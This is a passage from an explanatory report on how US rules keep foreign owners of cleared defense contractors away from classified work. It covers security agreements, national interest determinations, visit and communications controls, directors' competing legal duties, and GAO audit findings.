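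The parent also cannot freely dismiss an outside director who opposes it. SFA's parent had to give 20 days' notice, and the removal took effect only after the Defense Security Service stated that it did not object and approved a successor. The one exception was that the parent could remove an outside director immediately if this was necessary to prevent a possible violation of law or "possible damage to the Corporation", as long as it told the agency before or at the time of removal. An owner could interpret that wording very broadly, although the agency would still have to approve the replacement.

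Some decisions need the parent's written consent, regardless of how the directors vote. At SFA, these were most of the decisions that a proxy agreement reserves for the owner, plus purchases outside the ordinary course of business and most moves to end the agreement itself. Under an SSA, the owner has these vetoes as well as its everyday influence.

The boundary between business and classified work isn't always clear. Closing the weather radar line looks like a commercial decision, but its engineers may also spend part of their time on a classified radar. If half of them leave, the classified contract suffers. The outside directors could object that the parent was interfering with classified work, but they would first have to notice the connection and then persuade an officer.

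### The national interest determination

An SSA by itself gives a company access to ordinary secret and confidential information. For proscribed information, it generally needs a national interest determination, which confirms that access is consistent with US national security. There are five categories:

- top secret information
- communications security material, such as cryptographic equipment and keys, except for certain items that have no key or an unclassified one
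- restricted data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and also the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy
- special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than the classification level normally would
- sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources, methods or analysis

Some restricted data is classified only as secret or confidential, so a company with no top secret work may still need a determination. A favorable determination applies only to the American company and doesn't permit any disclosure to the owner.

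The Department of Defense decides on access for the contractors it oversees, but if the material belongs to another agency, that agency must also agree. That agency is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented intelligence, the Department of Energy for restricted data and the National Security Agency for communications security. If one of them refuses, the company is denied access only to that agency's category of material, but DCSA must then consider whether the reason for the refusal affects the company's clearance more broadly.

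Under the older procedure, which the Department of Defense's manual still describes, the Defense Security Service had 30 days to notify the agency requesting the work that it needed a determination. The agency then had 30 days to decide or to ask for another agency's agreement, and the other agency had 30 days to answer. A case could take 90 days even if everyone met the deadlines. The service also had to send senior officials a monthly list of cases pending for more than 30 days, which suggests that officials expected some to run late.

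Contractors had good reason to complain, because a company could win a contract and then have to wait for permission to do the most sensitive part of it. If it needed several categories of information, it had to wait for every agency to agree, and it might have to repeat the process for later contracts. Companies and law firms urged the government to abolish the determinations or, failing that, to presume approval for companies with good records and decide before the contract award.

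The Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) rejected a presumption of approval as too risky, and rejected evaluating companies that early because no agency had the capability to do it. But it moved the decision to the department that grants the clearance, which now decides on the approval and the clearance at the same time. A company can start work on each category of information as soon as the responsible agency agrees. An approval for intelligence, nuclear or communications security information carries over when a contract or the SSA is renewed on the same terms.

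The controlling agency still has 30 days to answer, but it can ask for more information instead. It then only has to provide an update every 30 days until it decides, and the rule sets no deadline for the decision.

### Section 842 and the close allies

The exemption Congress passed in August 2018, Section 842 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, covers American subsidiaries whose foreign parents are all in countries belonging to the "national technology and industrial base". The Code of Federal Regulations lists these countries as the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. An exempt subsidiary still needs an SSA.

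Every parent in the chain must qualify. If a British group holds the radar maker through a Dutch company, the exemption doesn't apply. SFA, with parents in Luxembourg and Hungary, wouldn't have qualified either.

The test is less strict about shareholders. The regulation defines a parent as an entity that owns a majority of another's voting securities, so a fund from a country outside the group could own 30 percent of the British company without ending the exemption. DCSA would still have to consider the fund when it assessed the company's overall foreign ownership, and it could ask for a stricter agreement.

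The exemption has made SSAs much more attractive to British, Canadian and Australian owners, because their subsidiaries can now see top secret information while the parent keeps its board seats. A private Italian or German owner must still choose between accepting a proxy agreement and keeping its voice under an SSA, which leaves it dependent on a government finding for the most sensitive work.

### Lighter arrangements

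A security control agreement (SCA) works much like a special security agreement (SSA), but the company can see proscribed information without a national interest determination. DCSA's example of an investor suited to an SCA is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of the voting stock, which gives it a board seat.

A company can move from an SSA to an SCA as its ownership changes. Law Insider's *Security Control Agreement* (2010) comes from a company with the same foreign parents as SFA. The company had an SSA while those parents owned about 88 percent of its shares. It sold shares to the public in November 2009 and signed an SCA ten months later.

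DCSA's predecessor did not always choose an agreement based on the size of the foreign owner's shareholding. Law Insider's *Security Control Agreement* (2016) covers SSL MDA Holdings, a space and communications company wholly owned by a Canadian-registered parent. The agreement describes this arrangement as unusual but states that the parent had its headquarters in the United States and served mainly as a link to the group's public shareholders, many of whom might be Americans, while SSL MDA was the group's highest decision-making body. The terms were stricter than an SCA's usual minimum of one outside director. The company needed at least as many outside directors as inside directors, and at least two outside directors had to join the parent's board. But the parent could keep any existing right to veto large deals, including unclassified contracts worth more than $25 million outside the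 normal course of business.

For the board resolution, DCSA's example is a British citizen whose 10 percent of the voting stock doesn't bring a board seat. In the resolution, the board must:

- identify the foreign shareholder
- describe the type and number of foreign-owned shares
- acknowledge the company's duty to comply with all industrial security requirements
- certify that the foreign owner does not need unauthorized access to classified information, will not have it and can be effectively kept from it

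The board sends copies of the resolution to its members and the company's key managers, and certifies every year that it is still in effect. The resolution adds no independent director, so the government relies on the existing board to police the shareholder.

A limited clearance leaves the foreign control in place and narrows the work instead. The Department of Defense's manual allows four kinds:

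- a joint venture that supports a cooperative arms program
- an American subsidiary that handles its parent government's own secrets
- a foreign-owned freight company that ships goods for the government sponsoring it
- a company that a US agency has a compelling need for and whose risk the agency accepts

In some cases, senior managers may be citizens of the owner's country, but the security officer must be American. The US government must have an industrial security agreement with that country, unless it makes an exception in extraordinary circumstances. The limits apply to every employee, including Americans. DCSA ends the clearance when the company no longer needs the information.

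### SSA or proxy agreement?

Under a proxy agreement, a parent that wants the radar maker's chief executive dismissed can only complain to the proxy holders. Under an SSA, it can put the dismissal to a board vote, though winning isn't easy. If the chief executive is one of the two officers on the board and votes against the motion, the inside directors need the votes of the other officer and at least one outside director. The parent might first use its shareholder powers to replace the chief executive on the board with another cleared officer.

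A foreign owner also has more say over who oversees it under an SSA than under a proxy agreement. Proxy holders nominate their own successors under DCSA's template, but SFA's parent filled every board vacancy, including outside directors' seats, subject to government approval. An SSA company doesn't have to be able to survive without its parent, so the parent may have leverage through loans or supplies even when it loses a vote.

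The proxy agreement's main advantage is that it allows access without a national interest determination. This matters a lot to a French-owned firm, but much less to a British-owned one that is already exempt from that requirement.

The two agreements also rest on different assumptions about the foreign owner. An SSA is based on the view that the owner is a legitimate business partner that could be dangerous in a limited area, so the owner is kept out of classified work but can help run the rest of the company. A proxy agreement is based on the view that any say in management could give the owner a route to the classified work, so the owner loses nearly all say. The SSA's assumption is reasonable for a company with a separate classified division and a large commercial business. It is much weaker for a company where most engineers work on classified radars, because the owner would influence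 the classified contracts by voting on next year's budget.

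## How are the owner and the classified work kept apart from day to day?

Many of the radar maker's employees may know the agreement with its parent only as a set of office rules about badges, email, visitors and the services their company may share with the rest of the group. Government-approved directors are responsible for these rules, and two employees do most of the daily work of applying them.

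### The directors

The Code of Federal Regulations sets nearly the same standard for trustees and outside directors as for proxy holders. All must be US citizens who live in the United States, hold a security clearance at the company's level, and have no earlier ties to the company, its owner or the other companies in the owner's group.

Proxy holders and trustees must be able to insulate the owner from the whole company, while outside directors only have to be able to separate the owner from the classified work. For example, an outside director can let the parent's representatives argue about the price of weather radars, but a proxy holder who let the parent set that price would be failing at the job.

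DCSA may also consider how many other boards a nominee sits on and for how long, presumably because a director who serves on many boards has less time for each. Service under the agreement does not count as prior involvement, so a director can stay on when the company signs a new agreement. According to the *FOCI Action Plan*, a web page from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS), a company that wanted fewer than the usual three such directors had to explain in a letter how the smaller group could do the work.

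### The committee and its two advisers

These directors do much of their security work on the government security committee, which every voting trust, proxy agreement, SSA and SCA requires. DCSA's *Proxy Agreement* template reserves the chair for a proxy holder, and the SSL MDA agreement in Law Insider's database reserves it for an outside director, so the committee's cleared officers can't chair it under either.

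The committee must maintain the company's rules for protecting classified information and make sure someone promptly investigates and reports any violation. It also oversees export-controlled information, meaning technical data whose transfer abroad or to foreigners US law restricts, even if the data is unclassified. Under the template, the committee meets every quarter, discusses sensitive matters in closed session and keeps minutes for DCSA to inspect. Each member signs a certificate on taking office and every year after, acknowledging that the government is relying on them to make the agreement work.

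The directors meet only four times a year, so they can't monitor the company's email or visitors themselves. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* assigns the daily work to the facility security officer, an employee who attends the committee's meetings as its principal adviser. A technology control officer advises the committee on export-controlled information and runs the company's procedures for keeping it from leaking.

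The company's management selects the facility security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. The regulation gives no reason, but the rule probably exists because the security officer receives the parent's visit requests and is often the first to notice a breach. If managers could replace an officer who kept turning the parent's people away, they could weaken the agreement without amending it. The chair's consent doesn't protect the officer's salary, staff or bonus, so managers could still make the job unpleasant without formally removing the officer. The template requires the chair's consent to the technology control officer's appointment, but it has no specific provision on that officer's removal.

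### Badges, escorts and export licenses

The agreement leaves most practical details to supplementary plans, which the company can revise with DCSA's approval without renegotiating the agreement. The regulation lists four of these plans, and DCSA does not treat the arrangement as final until it has approved those the company needs.

The technology control plan covers what people might see or overhear on the company's premises. The regulation requires the plan to prevent employees and visitors who are not US citizens from gaining access to information they are not authorized to see. It suggests measures such as distinctive badges, escorts, separate work areas and security briefings. At the radar maker, a British programmer on the weather radar team might wear a badge that doesn't open the military test hall. Before sharing any export-controlled data with the programmer, the company must have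 a government approval, such as an export license, that covers those specific data.

According to a 2020 DCSA web page, the plan applies to the owner's affiliates as well as to foreign citizens. It therefore covers an American who works for the foreign parent, whom a rule based only on citizenship would miss.

### Networks and telephones

The electronic communications plan is meant to stop the parent's IT department from reading the radar maker's email remotely, and to stop the parent from using email or calls to influence classified contracts. The company must diagram its networks in detail, showing which are shared with the group and which are protected from it. It must also describe its firewalls, monitoring, maintenance and, where appropriate, separate email servers. According to slides DCSA presented in 2023, the plan covers protections on the unclassified network and gives the company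 a way to monitor all its communications with affiliates.

The plan should also cover remote administration, because a separate mail server gives little protection if the parent's technicians have the administrator's password. DSS's 2016 guide for companies, *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, lists questions a company should ask itself before an inspection, including who has administrative rights, whom those people work for, where the servers and backups are, and who runs the help desk. If an outside firm manages the network, the company must explain how it will prevent that firm from causing an export violation.

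Phone calls are harder to control. The template counts them as electronic communications, along with faxes, videoconferences and instant messages, but *Electronic Communications*, an older guidance paper, acknowledged that automated tools for monitoring calls were limited. It suggested that logs kept by employees might be a better record than the phone company's list of long-distance calls. By 2020, DCSA's website listed a memo entitled "Removal of Phone Log Requirement", so employees apparently no longer had to log every call. The company must still explain in its plan how it handles calls with the group.

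DCSA also gave companies 45 days after signing the agreement to submit this plan and warned that missing the deadline could affect their clearance. A deadline that falls after signing is hard to reconcile with the current regulation, under which the arrangement isn't final until DCSA has approved the required plans.

### Shared services

Companies in the same group often share payroll systems, lawyers and insurers to save money. DSS worried that any shared service could give the owner some leverage, even payroll software that an affiliate provides at a below-market price.

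The affiliated operations plan lists every such arrangement, along with its risks and how the company will control them. It must say who provides the service, who pays, what data the two sides exchange and what it would cost the company to do the work itself. DSS defined the category very broadly. It included:

- sending the group an annual report on employees' pay, even if the stated purpose is to standardize salaries
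- doing an affiliate's accounts, although in this case the cleared company is the one providing the service
- using the same medical insurer as an affiliate
- lending an accountant to an affiliate as its part-time treasurer
- asking an affiliate's lawyer for advice, even if the advice is not binding

Listing a service doesn't mean the company has to give it up. For job advertisements on the parent's website, the guide focused mainly on whether the parent screened the applications first. For financial reports, it suggested combining the figures for classified programs and hiding the names of customers and locations. The limits on internal audits were stricter. The parent's experts could help plan an audit, but the company's own staff or an outside firm had to carry it out, and the company's board decided whether to accept the recommendations.

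DSS would refuse a service if, for example, it gave an affiliate access to government customers' accounts, or if the people providing it might come across classified information. It would also refuse if the service made the company no longer look like a separate business to its own employees or customers. DSS rejected the argument that some sharing is harmless, because any sharing gives the parent some leverage. That seems right in principle, but sharing an insurer is a very small risk compared with sharing a network administrator.

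The current template is less strict about some services. If the radar maker and its parent hire the same outside accounting firm, a majority of the committee can approve the arrangement and describe it to DCSA within ten days, though DCSA can make the committee reverse its decision. If the radar maker uses the parent's technology on a classified contract, it must tell the agency that awarded the contract, unless that agency has said in writing that it doesn't want such notices.

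According to the guide, companies could expect two or three rounds of edits to the plan with DSS before the final draft went to several other offices, any of which could raise new concerns. DSS called the plan "often the most detailed governance document" that a company under one of these agreements uses.

### Shared buildings

A cleared company generally may not share an address with its foreign parent or an affiliate. DCSA may also object to a shared campus or adjoining buildings if the proximity would make it harder for the company to comply with its agreement. A company near an affiliate must submit a facilities location plan, and one that wants to move closer must get the plan approved first.

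DSS's *Facilities Location Plan Template* (2012) asked for floor plans marked with the occupant of each space, the access controls and every common area, including parking lots, cafeterias and gyms. The company also had to explain why it needed to be so close to its owner and how it would keep its own "sovereign space". Cafeterias probably had to be marked because a locked laboratory does little to separate engineers from the two companies who eat lunch together every day.

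Both the company and its affiliates had to acknowledge in writing that serious or systemic breaches could lead DSS to require them to move to separate sites. Because moving a radar factory is expensive, this gave the parent a financial reason to prevent breaches.

### Visits

Under the template's visit rules, an employee of the radar maker needs approval to see the parent's staff in Paris, just as the parent's staff need approval to come to the factory. A meeting at a hotel counts as a visit, and the committee may decide that certain phone and video conferences count too.

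Each visit needs its own written request, which goes to the facility security officer and then to a proxy holder whom the committee's chair has designated to decide on visits. A DCSA official must also approve any visit of more than 30 consecutive business days, or visits totaling more than 200 days in a year.

DCSA noted in 2020 that many agreements called for seven days' notice of visits, but it let each committee set its own period in writing. In an emergency, the company could approve a visit after it happened.

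An SSA allows somewhat easier contact. According to DCSA's comparison of the agreements, a company with an SSA may have "routine business visits" from its owner's group, with a notice period set by the committee. Proxy agreements and voting trusts have no such category, and an owner that has given up its votes has less reason to send people over.

Some owners negotiated even more freedom. Under the SSL MDA agreement, the Canadian-registered parent could keep any existing right to meet the company's staff about administrative, financial and operational matters without going through the approval procedure. The company only had to keep records of the meetings.

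### The annual report and meeting

Starting one year after the agreement takes effect, the committee's chair must send DCSA an annual report on how the company has carried it out. The report must cover every breach, "whether inadvertent or intentional", and what the company did to prevent another. It must also describe changes to security procedures, senior personnel, ownership and organization, including changes that have not happened yet.

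DCSA's proxy template makes the chief executive jointly responsible for submitting the report and requires several additions:

- a statement that someone has reviewed the records of all visits and communications with the owner's group and found them in order
- a chronological list of any classified or export-controlled information that went to the group, with the government authorization for each transfer
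- the company's current classified contracts and the share of its income that comes from each
- any attempt by the group to direct the company in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified contracts
- the company's foreign owners and creditors and its significant foreign sources of income

The company must also attach the new edition of the SF 328, the form on foreign interests, according to the law firm Crowell's *New SF 328 for Foreign Ownership Control and Influence Assessments Approved*.

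DCSA meets the committee at least once a year to discuss breaches, practical problems and whether any controls need adjusting. Under the proxy template, the chief executive, the finance chief, the facility security officer and the foreign parent also attend. Including the parent makes sense when discussing what the rules require, but the proxy holders may be reluctant to describe its bad behavior in front of its representatives. They don't have to wait for the meeting, though, because everyone who signs the agreement must promptly report possible violations to DCSA.

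The company writes the annual report itself, so the report's reliability depends on DCSA's checks. During security inspections, DSS asked for documents showing that a company had followed its affiliated operations plan and expected to interview employees who knew about the shared services. If inspectors found an unapproved service, the company could get a lower security rating or even have trouble with its clearance.

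### A request from the parent's engineer

Suppose an engineer at the foreign parent emails a colleague at the radar maker, which has a proxy agreement based on DCSA's template. She asks for the results of last month's antenna tests and a visit to the test site in two weeks.

The colleague shouldn't send anything yet. He should pass the email to the facility security officer, who files the visit request, while the technology control officer works out what kind of data she has asked for. The answer depends on the data:

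| Test results | What the radar maker can do |
|---|---|
| Classified | Refuse, unless the US government has authorized the transfer |
| Unclassified but export-controlled | Refuse, unless an export license or similar approval covers the transfer |
| Neither classified nor export-controlled | Send them, provided that the committee has approved any joint project they are for |

The visit needs separate approval. The engineer has to state its exact purpose in writing, and if she writes only "to discuss antennas", the security officer can refuse to accept the request. The designated proxy holder has to decide on a complete request within six calendar days of the security officer receiving it. He might refuse a visit to the test site but approve a conference-room meeting about weather radar antennas.

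If she comes, she will probably wear a visitor's badge and have an escort. Afterwards, the company records the date, the place, who was there and what they discussed. At their next committee meeting, the proxy holders review all the visit records filed since the previous meeting. They check whether the visitors followed the procedures and whether their colleague had good enough reasons for approving each visit.

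Most of this stays in the company's files, where DCSA can inspect it. But the parent promised in the agreement not to seek classified information, so if the test results were classified, her email may have broken that promise even though she received nothing. The radar maker would then have to tell DCSA, because it must report anything that "may" be a violation. If she had also pressed her colleague to postpone a military test so that the parent's product could use the site first, the proxy holders would have to report that immediately as an attempt to influence the company. If the radar maker obtained a license and sent her export-controlled results, it would list the transfer in the annual report and attach a copy of the license.

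Under an SSA, an outside director would take the proxy holder's place, and a meeting about weather radars might qualify as a routine business visit. The classified results would still be off limits to her.

### Influence that leaves no record

The plans work best against activities that leave a record, such as file transfers and visits. An owner can also affect classified work through the budget, without asking about it. The DSS guide recommended leaving final budget decisions to the cleared company's board. This is a safeguard under a proxy agreement, but a weaker one under an SSA, where the owner's representatives sit on that board. SSL MDA's parent could also keep any existing right to veto capital spending of more than $5 million outside the normal course of business. An owner that refuses to pay for a new test chamber may only want to save money, but the refusal could still affect the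 classified radar if it needed the chamber.

The owner can also influence the radar maker's employees through their career prospects. Under the proxy template, the owner's group needs the committee's approval to recruit them, so the parent can't simply reward a helpful manager with a job in Paris, but the manager may still hope for one. The DSS guide also told companies to consider whether their employees took part in the group's training, exchange or mentoring programs, where a manager could get to know people who might hire her later.

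The template allows employees of the two companies to meet away from their offices for purely social reasons, but someone who was there must report the meeting in writing afterwards. If an engineer answers a question from a friend at the other company over dinner and never reports the dinner, DCSA can review the whole file without noticing that anything is missing. *Electronic Communications* recommended teaching employees the reasons for the controls as well as the procedures, which is sensible when so much depends on their cooperation.

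## To whom do proxy holders and outside directors owe loyalty?

The radar maker's directors will eventually face a decision that would help American security but cost the foreign parent money. Corporate law and the agreement with the government may then require different choices.

Under corporate law, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, this applies even to a director chosen by one shareholder. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders. Panhandle was about to distribute its shares in Anadarko to its own stockholders when Anadarko's board, which Panhandle controlled, changed some contracts in Panhandle's favor. The court found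 that the board had owed no duty to the stockholders who were about to receive the shares.

By that standard, directors who turned down a profitable order to protect US security would be failing the parent, unless the agreement had changed their duties.

### What the agreements tell directors to do

In its online guidance, DCSA asks directors to do what they believe is best for the company, "but consistent with the national security concerns of the United States". This sounds like an ordinary directorship with one limit.

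DCSA's proxy template puts these loyalties in a different order. Proxy holders must use their "Best Efforts", which means acting in good faith and in what they believe to be the US national interest. They must also serve the company and its shareholders, but only where this does not conflict with the national interest. They follow state law only where the agreement does not override it. They must also take as much care as an ordinarily prudent person would in their position.

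Suppose the radar maker can buy steel cabinets from Mexico or pay 10 percent more for American ones. The purchase doesn't involve secrets, so under the online guidance the directors should choose the cheaper cabinets. Under the template, a proxy holder who sincerely believed that the national interest included American steel jobs could argue for paying more. DCSA probably didn't intend this, but "national interest" is much broader than "national security".

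Verstein (2018), a law professor, interviewed officials, lawyers and board members for *The Corporate Governance of National Security* and noticed a similar problem with outside directors. In theory, he wrote, they would have to pursue a strategy that improved security only trivially, even at outrageous expense to the company. The proxy template does require holders to protect the parent's legitimate economic interests, but they do this through the same "Best Efforts", so the national interest comes first there too.

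The Defense Security Service described the duty differently in its 2018 white paper. It reminded boards of their fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to shareholders and told them to be ready to "serve multiple masters".

Directors who get the balance wrong face little financial risk. Under the proxy template, the company and the parent must cover any claim arising from a holder's service, except gross negligence or willful misconduct. One or both must also pay the holder's legal costs during the case. If the parent sued a proxy holder for rejecting a profitable order, it could have to pay both sides' lawyers. Verstein found a similar promise in the sample SSA and considered it unusually generous.

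### Does the security duty really come first?

The legal basis for putting US national security first is weaker than it sounds, although lawyers who advise these companies often treat that ranking as settled. Brower and Capito (2025), for example, write in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that directors' fiduciary duties are to US national security first and to the company and its shareholders second.

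It normally takes a federal law or regulation to preempt state law, so the agreement that the parent, the company and the proxy holders sign can't do it alone. Verstein was careful to write that the agreements "purportedly" preempt directors' duties.

Delaware law also restricts contracts that interfere with directors' loyalty. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce parts of a merger agreement that would have kept Paramount's directors from doing their duty to shareholders when a better offer arrived. A Delaware corporation can't use its charter to excuse directors from liability for disloyalty. But a limited liability company can waive the duty of loyalty, and directors of a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic uses, can weigh a public purpose against profit.

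The government's case has improved since Verstein wrote, because the operating manual behind the agreements is now a federal regulation. It's still unclear whether that regulation displaces a director's duties under state law.

For a wholly owned company, the owner's consent is a better argument. Under *Anadarko*, the directors manage the subsidiary for the parent, and this parent, unlike Paramount's shareholders, has agreed in writing that they should put the United States first. The parent would have a hard time persuading a judge that the directors betrayed it by doing so.

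Consent helps much less if the public owns 20 percent of the radar maker, because those shareholders never signed the agreement. They may have read about it before they bought their shares, but it isn't clear that buying them waived the directors' duty of loyalty. Creditors, who can sue on the company's behalf if it becomes insolvent, didn't sign it either.

Sometimes there is no real conflict, because directors may not knowingly break the law to make money. Delaware courts treat this as disloyal even when the company profits. If the parent asks for classified test data without authorization, the directors would have to refuse even without a mitigation agreement.

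Some scholars want to take this further, using a doctrine named after the Delaware case *Caremark* (1996), which makes directors liable if, in bad faith, they fail to monitor whether their company is obeying the law. *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy* (2026) describes this doctrine as turning outside security risks into obligations for the board. Slawotsky (2024) argues that national security could count as "mission critical" to a company. A board that failed to monitor it would then be disloyal, and its members would lose their right to indemnity and the deference courts usually give to business decisions.

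This argument is fairly convincing for a defense contractor that would lose most of its business without a clearance. But a duty to watch for violations doesn't require directors to refuse a lawful order.

No court appears to have decided which duty prevails. Verstein cites two cases that come close:

- In *Alkanani v. Aegis Defense Services* (2013), a federal court found that a foreign parent was not liable for its subsidiary's alleged wrongs, because the mitigation agreement left the parent too little influence. The parent owned the whole company, and two members of its board were also inside directors of the subsidiary.
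- In *Scheidt v. DRS Technologies* (2012), shareholders claimed that managers had favored a foreign buyer because it would be an absentee owner who couldn't easily fire them. A New Jersey court rejected the argument.

Neither court had to decide what a director should do when security and profit conflict. The question may rarely reach a judge, because the parent would be suing people it had promised to indemnify, over an agreement that its subsidiary's main customer interprets. There is so little legal authority that any answer is tentative, but the security duty probably comes first at a solvent, wholly owned contractor, mainly because the owner agreed to it.

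### Who chooses, pays and removes the directors

With so little case law, directors' incentives may matter more than their formal duties. Because DCSA must approve the owner's nominees, companies look for people it is unlikely to reject. Verstein found that outside directors usually had military or intelligence backgrounds, though some came from corporate security. Many had worked for DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, and a recent head of that agency sat on three of these boards. Holland & Knight's *FOCI Mitigation* (2024), a podcast from a law firm that keeps its own list of candidates, says outside directors are typically former officials and retired military officers, perhaps generals. No public count exists because the government doesn't release the directors' names.

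Some of these directors were bad at running a business. People in the industry told Verstein about a retired admiral or general who couldn't use a laptop, and another whose private jargon only his longtime assistant could translate.

The government had a similar problem during the Second World War, when it took over German-owned companies. At the chemical company General Dyestuff, the official in charge removed 80 percent of the board, including the president, Ernst Halbach, whom he considered a front for the enemy. The replacements knew too little about the business, so the company soon hired Halbach back as a consultant and, according to Verstein, paid him more than the chief executive.

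By 2018 the Defense Security Service wanted board members with more varied backgrounds. It warned that a board of only security experts might enforce the agreement to the letter while the business failed, and that a board of only business executives might make money at the expense of security. It planned to judge each nominee by what the board as a whole was missing.

Most outside directors received five-figure stipends when Verstein did his interviews, although some positions may have paid $200,000. He cites a 1996 GAO report about a director who earned $50,000 for eight days' work a year, and he found people sitting on ten or more boards. The Defense Security Service later said it expected to reject nominees who already sat on more than three other boards, unless there was good reason for an exception.

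According to Holland & Knight, the parties can agree at the start that directors' pay will rise later if the company meets business targets. This gives directors some reason to care about profits without letting the owner reward them for a particular vote.

Outside directors are difficult to remove under the formal rules, and companies almost never do it. A former senior official at the Defense Security Service told Verstein that they knew of no removals in their five years there. The official said a company would need to make its case in writing, preferably showing that the director was harming both the business and national security through conduct "like literally never showing up to a board meeting". One interviewee advised companies to think of proxy holders as "lifetime appointments".

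Brower and Capito warn that a director who objects to being replaced may tell the government that the parent is trying to gain improper control. Even if the accusation is baseless, the parent then has to defend itself to DCSA, the agency that controls its subsidiary's clearance. The same rule protects both a lazy director and one who is resisting the owner, and DCSA may find it hard to tell them apart.

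Holland & Knight notes that even an American buyer of the company needs DCSA's approval to dismiss the outside directors or proxy holders, and that getting it can take close to a year.

DCSA has a more direct remedy. In 2018 the agency, then called the Defense Security Service, said it would give directors who neglected their security responsibilities notice and a chance to respond, then withdraw its approval of them if national security required it. It announced no similar step for directors who neglected the shareholders.

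### Capture by the owner

The owner can still influence directors. It chooses the original directors, and Verstein assumes owners are good at spotting candidates who will be responsive to them. Many directors want seats on several boards, so they have a reason to avoid a reputation for being uncooperative. Holland & Knight calls the field "a relatively small world" in which people know each other and make referrals.

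Verstein also describes two cases from GAO's audits. One proxy holder ran a consulting company that did substantial business with the foreign investor. Another became the contractor's chief executive and earned almost six times his stipend as a proxy holder. This violated the proxy agreement, but the Defense Security Service did not notice immediately, and he remained a proxy holder after it found out.

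The consulting business is the clearer example of capture, because the foreign investor could take its business elsewhere. At a company with a proxy agreement, the proxy holders are responsible for appointing managers, so the second case may have been self-dealing by the proxy holders, who were supposed to be independent. Two cases can't show how common either problem is.

A military background doesn't necessarily protect against capture. The parent often employs retired officers too, and Verstein suspects that outside directors may trust them too readily. Directors who know little about the business may also rely on managers who identify with the parent.

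### Too much caution

The opposite danger is that directors spend the owner's money to please the government. The directors don't pay for extra security measures, and neither does the government, at least at first. Verstein suggests that a board might drop profitable business in another country for a trivial gain in security. Owners who expect this will probably charge the government more from the start.

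He offers this mainly as a theory, with little direct evidence. One director told him that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to make sure that an unclassified contract didn't indirectly undermine its classified ones. A senior official replied that failing to comply would have cost the company $2 billion. No one can judge whether the $30 million was excessive without knowing how likely a breach was.

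According to Verstein, some people see the board seats as a retirement subsidy for officials who used to oversee the industry. If so, officials may go easy on companies while still in government because those companies might one day offer them a seat.

Verstein suggests paying directors partly in the contractor's own shares, which they couldn't sell right away. They would then lose money if the company wasted its profits or lost its contracts because of a leak. But many wholly owned subsidiaries have no separate shares to give, and the arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that directors be disinterested.

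Directors may also become too loyal to the contractor. Brower and Capito advise parents to remind outside directors that what is good for the subsidiary isn't always good for national security. Closing a production line may hurt the radar maker's managers and workers, but it can benefit the parent without harming security.

### A profitable foreign sale

Suppose a Gulf airport authority wants to buy the radar maker's unclassified airport radars, a sale that would earn $6 million in profit. The security committee dislikes the deal because the customer's engineers would spend three months at the factory, near the classified test hall.

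If the radars need an export license, the company can't make the sale without one, whatever the parent wants. If the government grants the license, it has accepted the export but may not have considered the visiting engineers.

The directors should first look for a way to make the sale safe. If a separate test site would cost $1 million and remove the risk, the company could still make $5 million. Under the proxy template, directors must serve the shareholders unless this conflicts with the national interest, so they would probably violate their duty if they rejected the sale without considering such a fix.

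If they can't find one, proxy holders can refuse the order, provided they have looked into it carefully and honestly believe refusing is in the national interest. The parent could ask DCSA to remove them for failing to protect its economic interests, but DCSA is unlikely to punish them for being careful with secrets.

An SSA could produce a different result. Under DCSA's guidance, the security committee must make sure the company does nothing harmful to its classified contracts, but it has no general veto over sales. On the board of seven, the inside directors and officers could together approve the sale, but the outside directors could use their majority on the committee to insist on the separate test site, or report the danger to DCSA. They would have a much weaker case for intervening if they only disliked the customer.

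### A classified program that loses money

Suppose a classified radar program is losing $4 million a year, with two years left on the contract, and the parent company wants to close it.

Under a proxy agreement, the parent can't order this, and the proxy holders should refuse to do it halfway through the contract, because the government would not get its radar. They could still cut costs or ask the government for a better price.

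When the contract ends, the proxy holders don't automatically have to bid for another. If another company can make the radar, they can serve the parent's interests by leaving the radar business. If the radar maker is the only supplier, the template's wording would support continuing to make it at a loss, and the parent would in effect be subsidizing the US military. The government would have little reason to raise the price while the proxy holders kept delivering. Their best argument for stopping would be that the losses threatened the whole company, and therefore its other classified contracts.

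DCSA's proxy template gives the parent the right to request a sale, so it could also ask the proxy holders to sell the radar program to another cleared contractor, if the government agreed to transfer the contract. The government would keep its radar and the parent would stop losing money.

The parent might find it harder to get out of this program under an SSA, where it keeps its votes, than under a proxy agreement, where it gives them up. Under an SSA, the parent has promised not to influence classified contracts, and its inside directors can't see classified information even when, as Verstein notes, they need it to understand the business risks. Those directors could complain about the company's overall losses, but the outside directors and cleared officers would have to decide what to do about the program. The SSA rights that Brower and Capito list let a parent block a sale of substantially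 all the company's assets, but don't let it demand the sale of one program.

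## What have government audits found about the oversight?

GAO has examined what some directors and inspectors did in practice under these agreements. After its early work on special security agreements (SSAs), it published two reports mainly about foreign-owned contractors, in 1996 and 2005. Its 2004, 2018 and 2026 reports cover all cleared contractors, most of which have no foreign owner, so they are better evidence of how often inspectors visit than of how foreign owners behave.

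### Inside 14 companies, 1996

Between August 1992 and February 1995, GAO examined 14 companies. Thirteen were among the 54 that then had a voting trust, proxy agreement or SSA. The other was an aerospace company with four foreign minority investors and a one-off memorandum of agreement. Any one of the investors' directors could block the company's annual budget. GAO chose the companies for features such as foreign government ownership and sensitive work, so its findings don't necessarily hold for the other 41 companies with a voting trust, proxy agreement or SSA.

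The auditors read board minutes, visitor logs and international phone bills, and interviewed managers, inspectors and the government-approved directors. Some companies had far more contact with their owners than others:

| Type of agreement | Recorded contact | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 236 visits, lasting about seven days on average | One year |
| SSA | 44 visits | One year |
| Proxy agreement | 322 approved requests for contact, 94 of which allowed repeated contact for three months | One year |
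| Proxy agreement | 1,912 phone contacts | One year |
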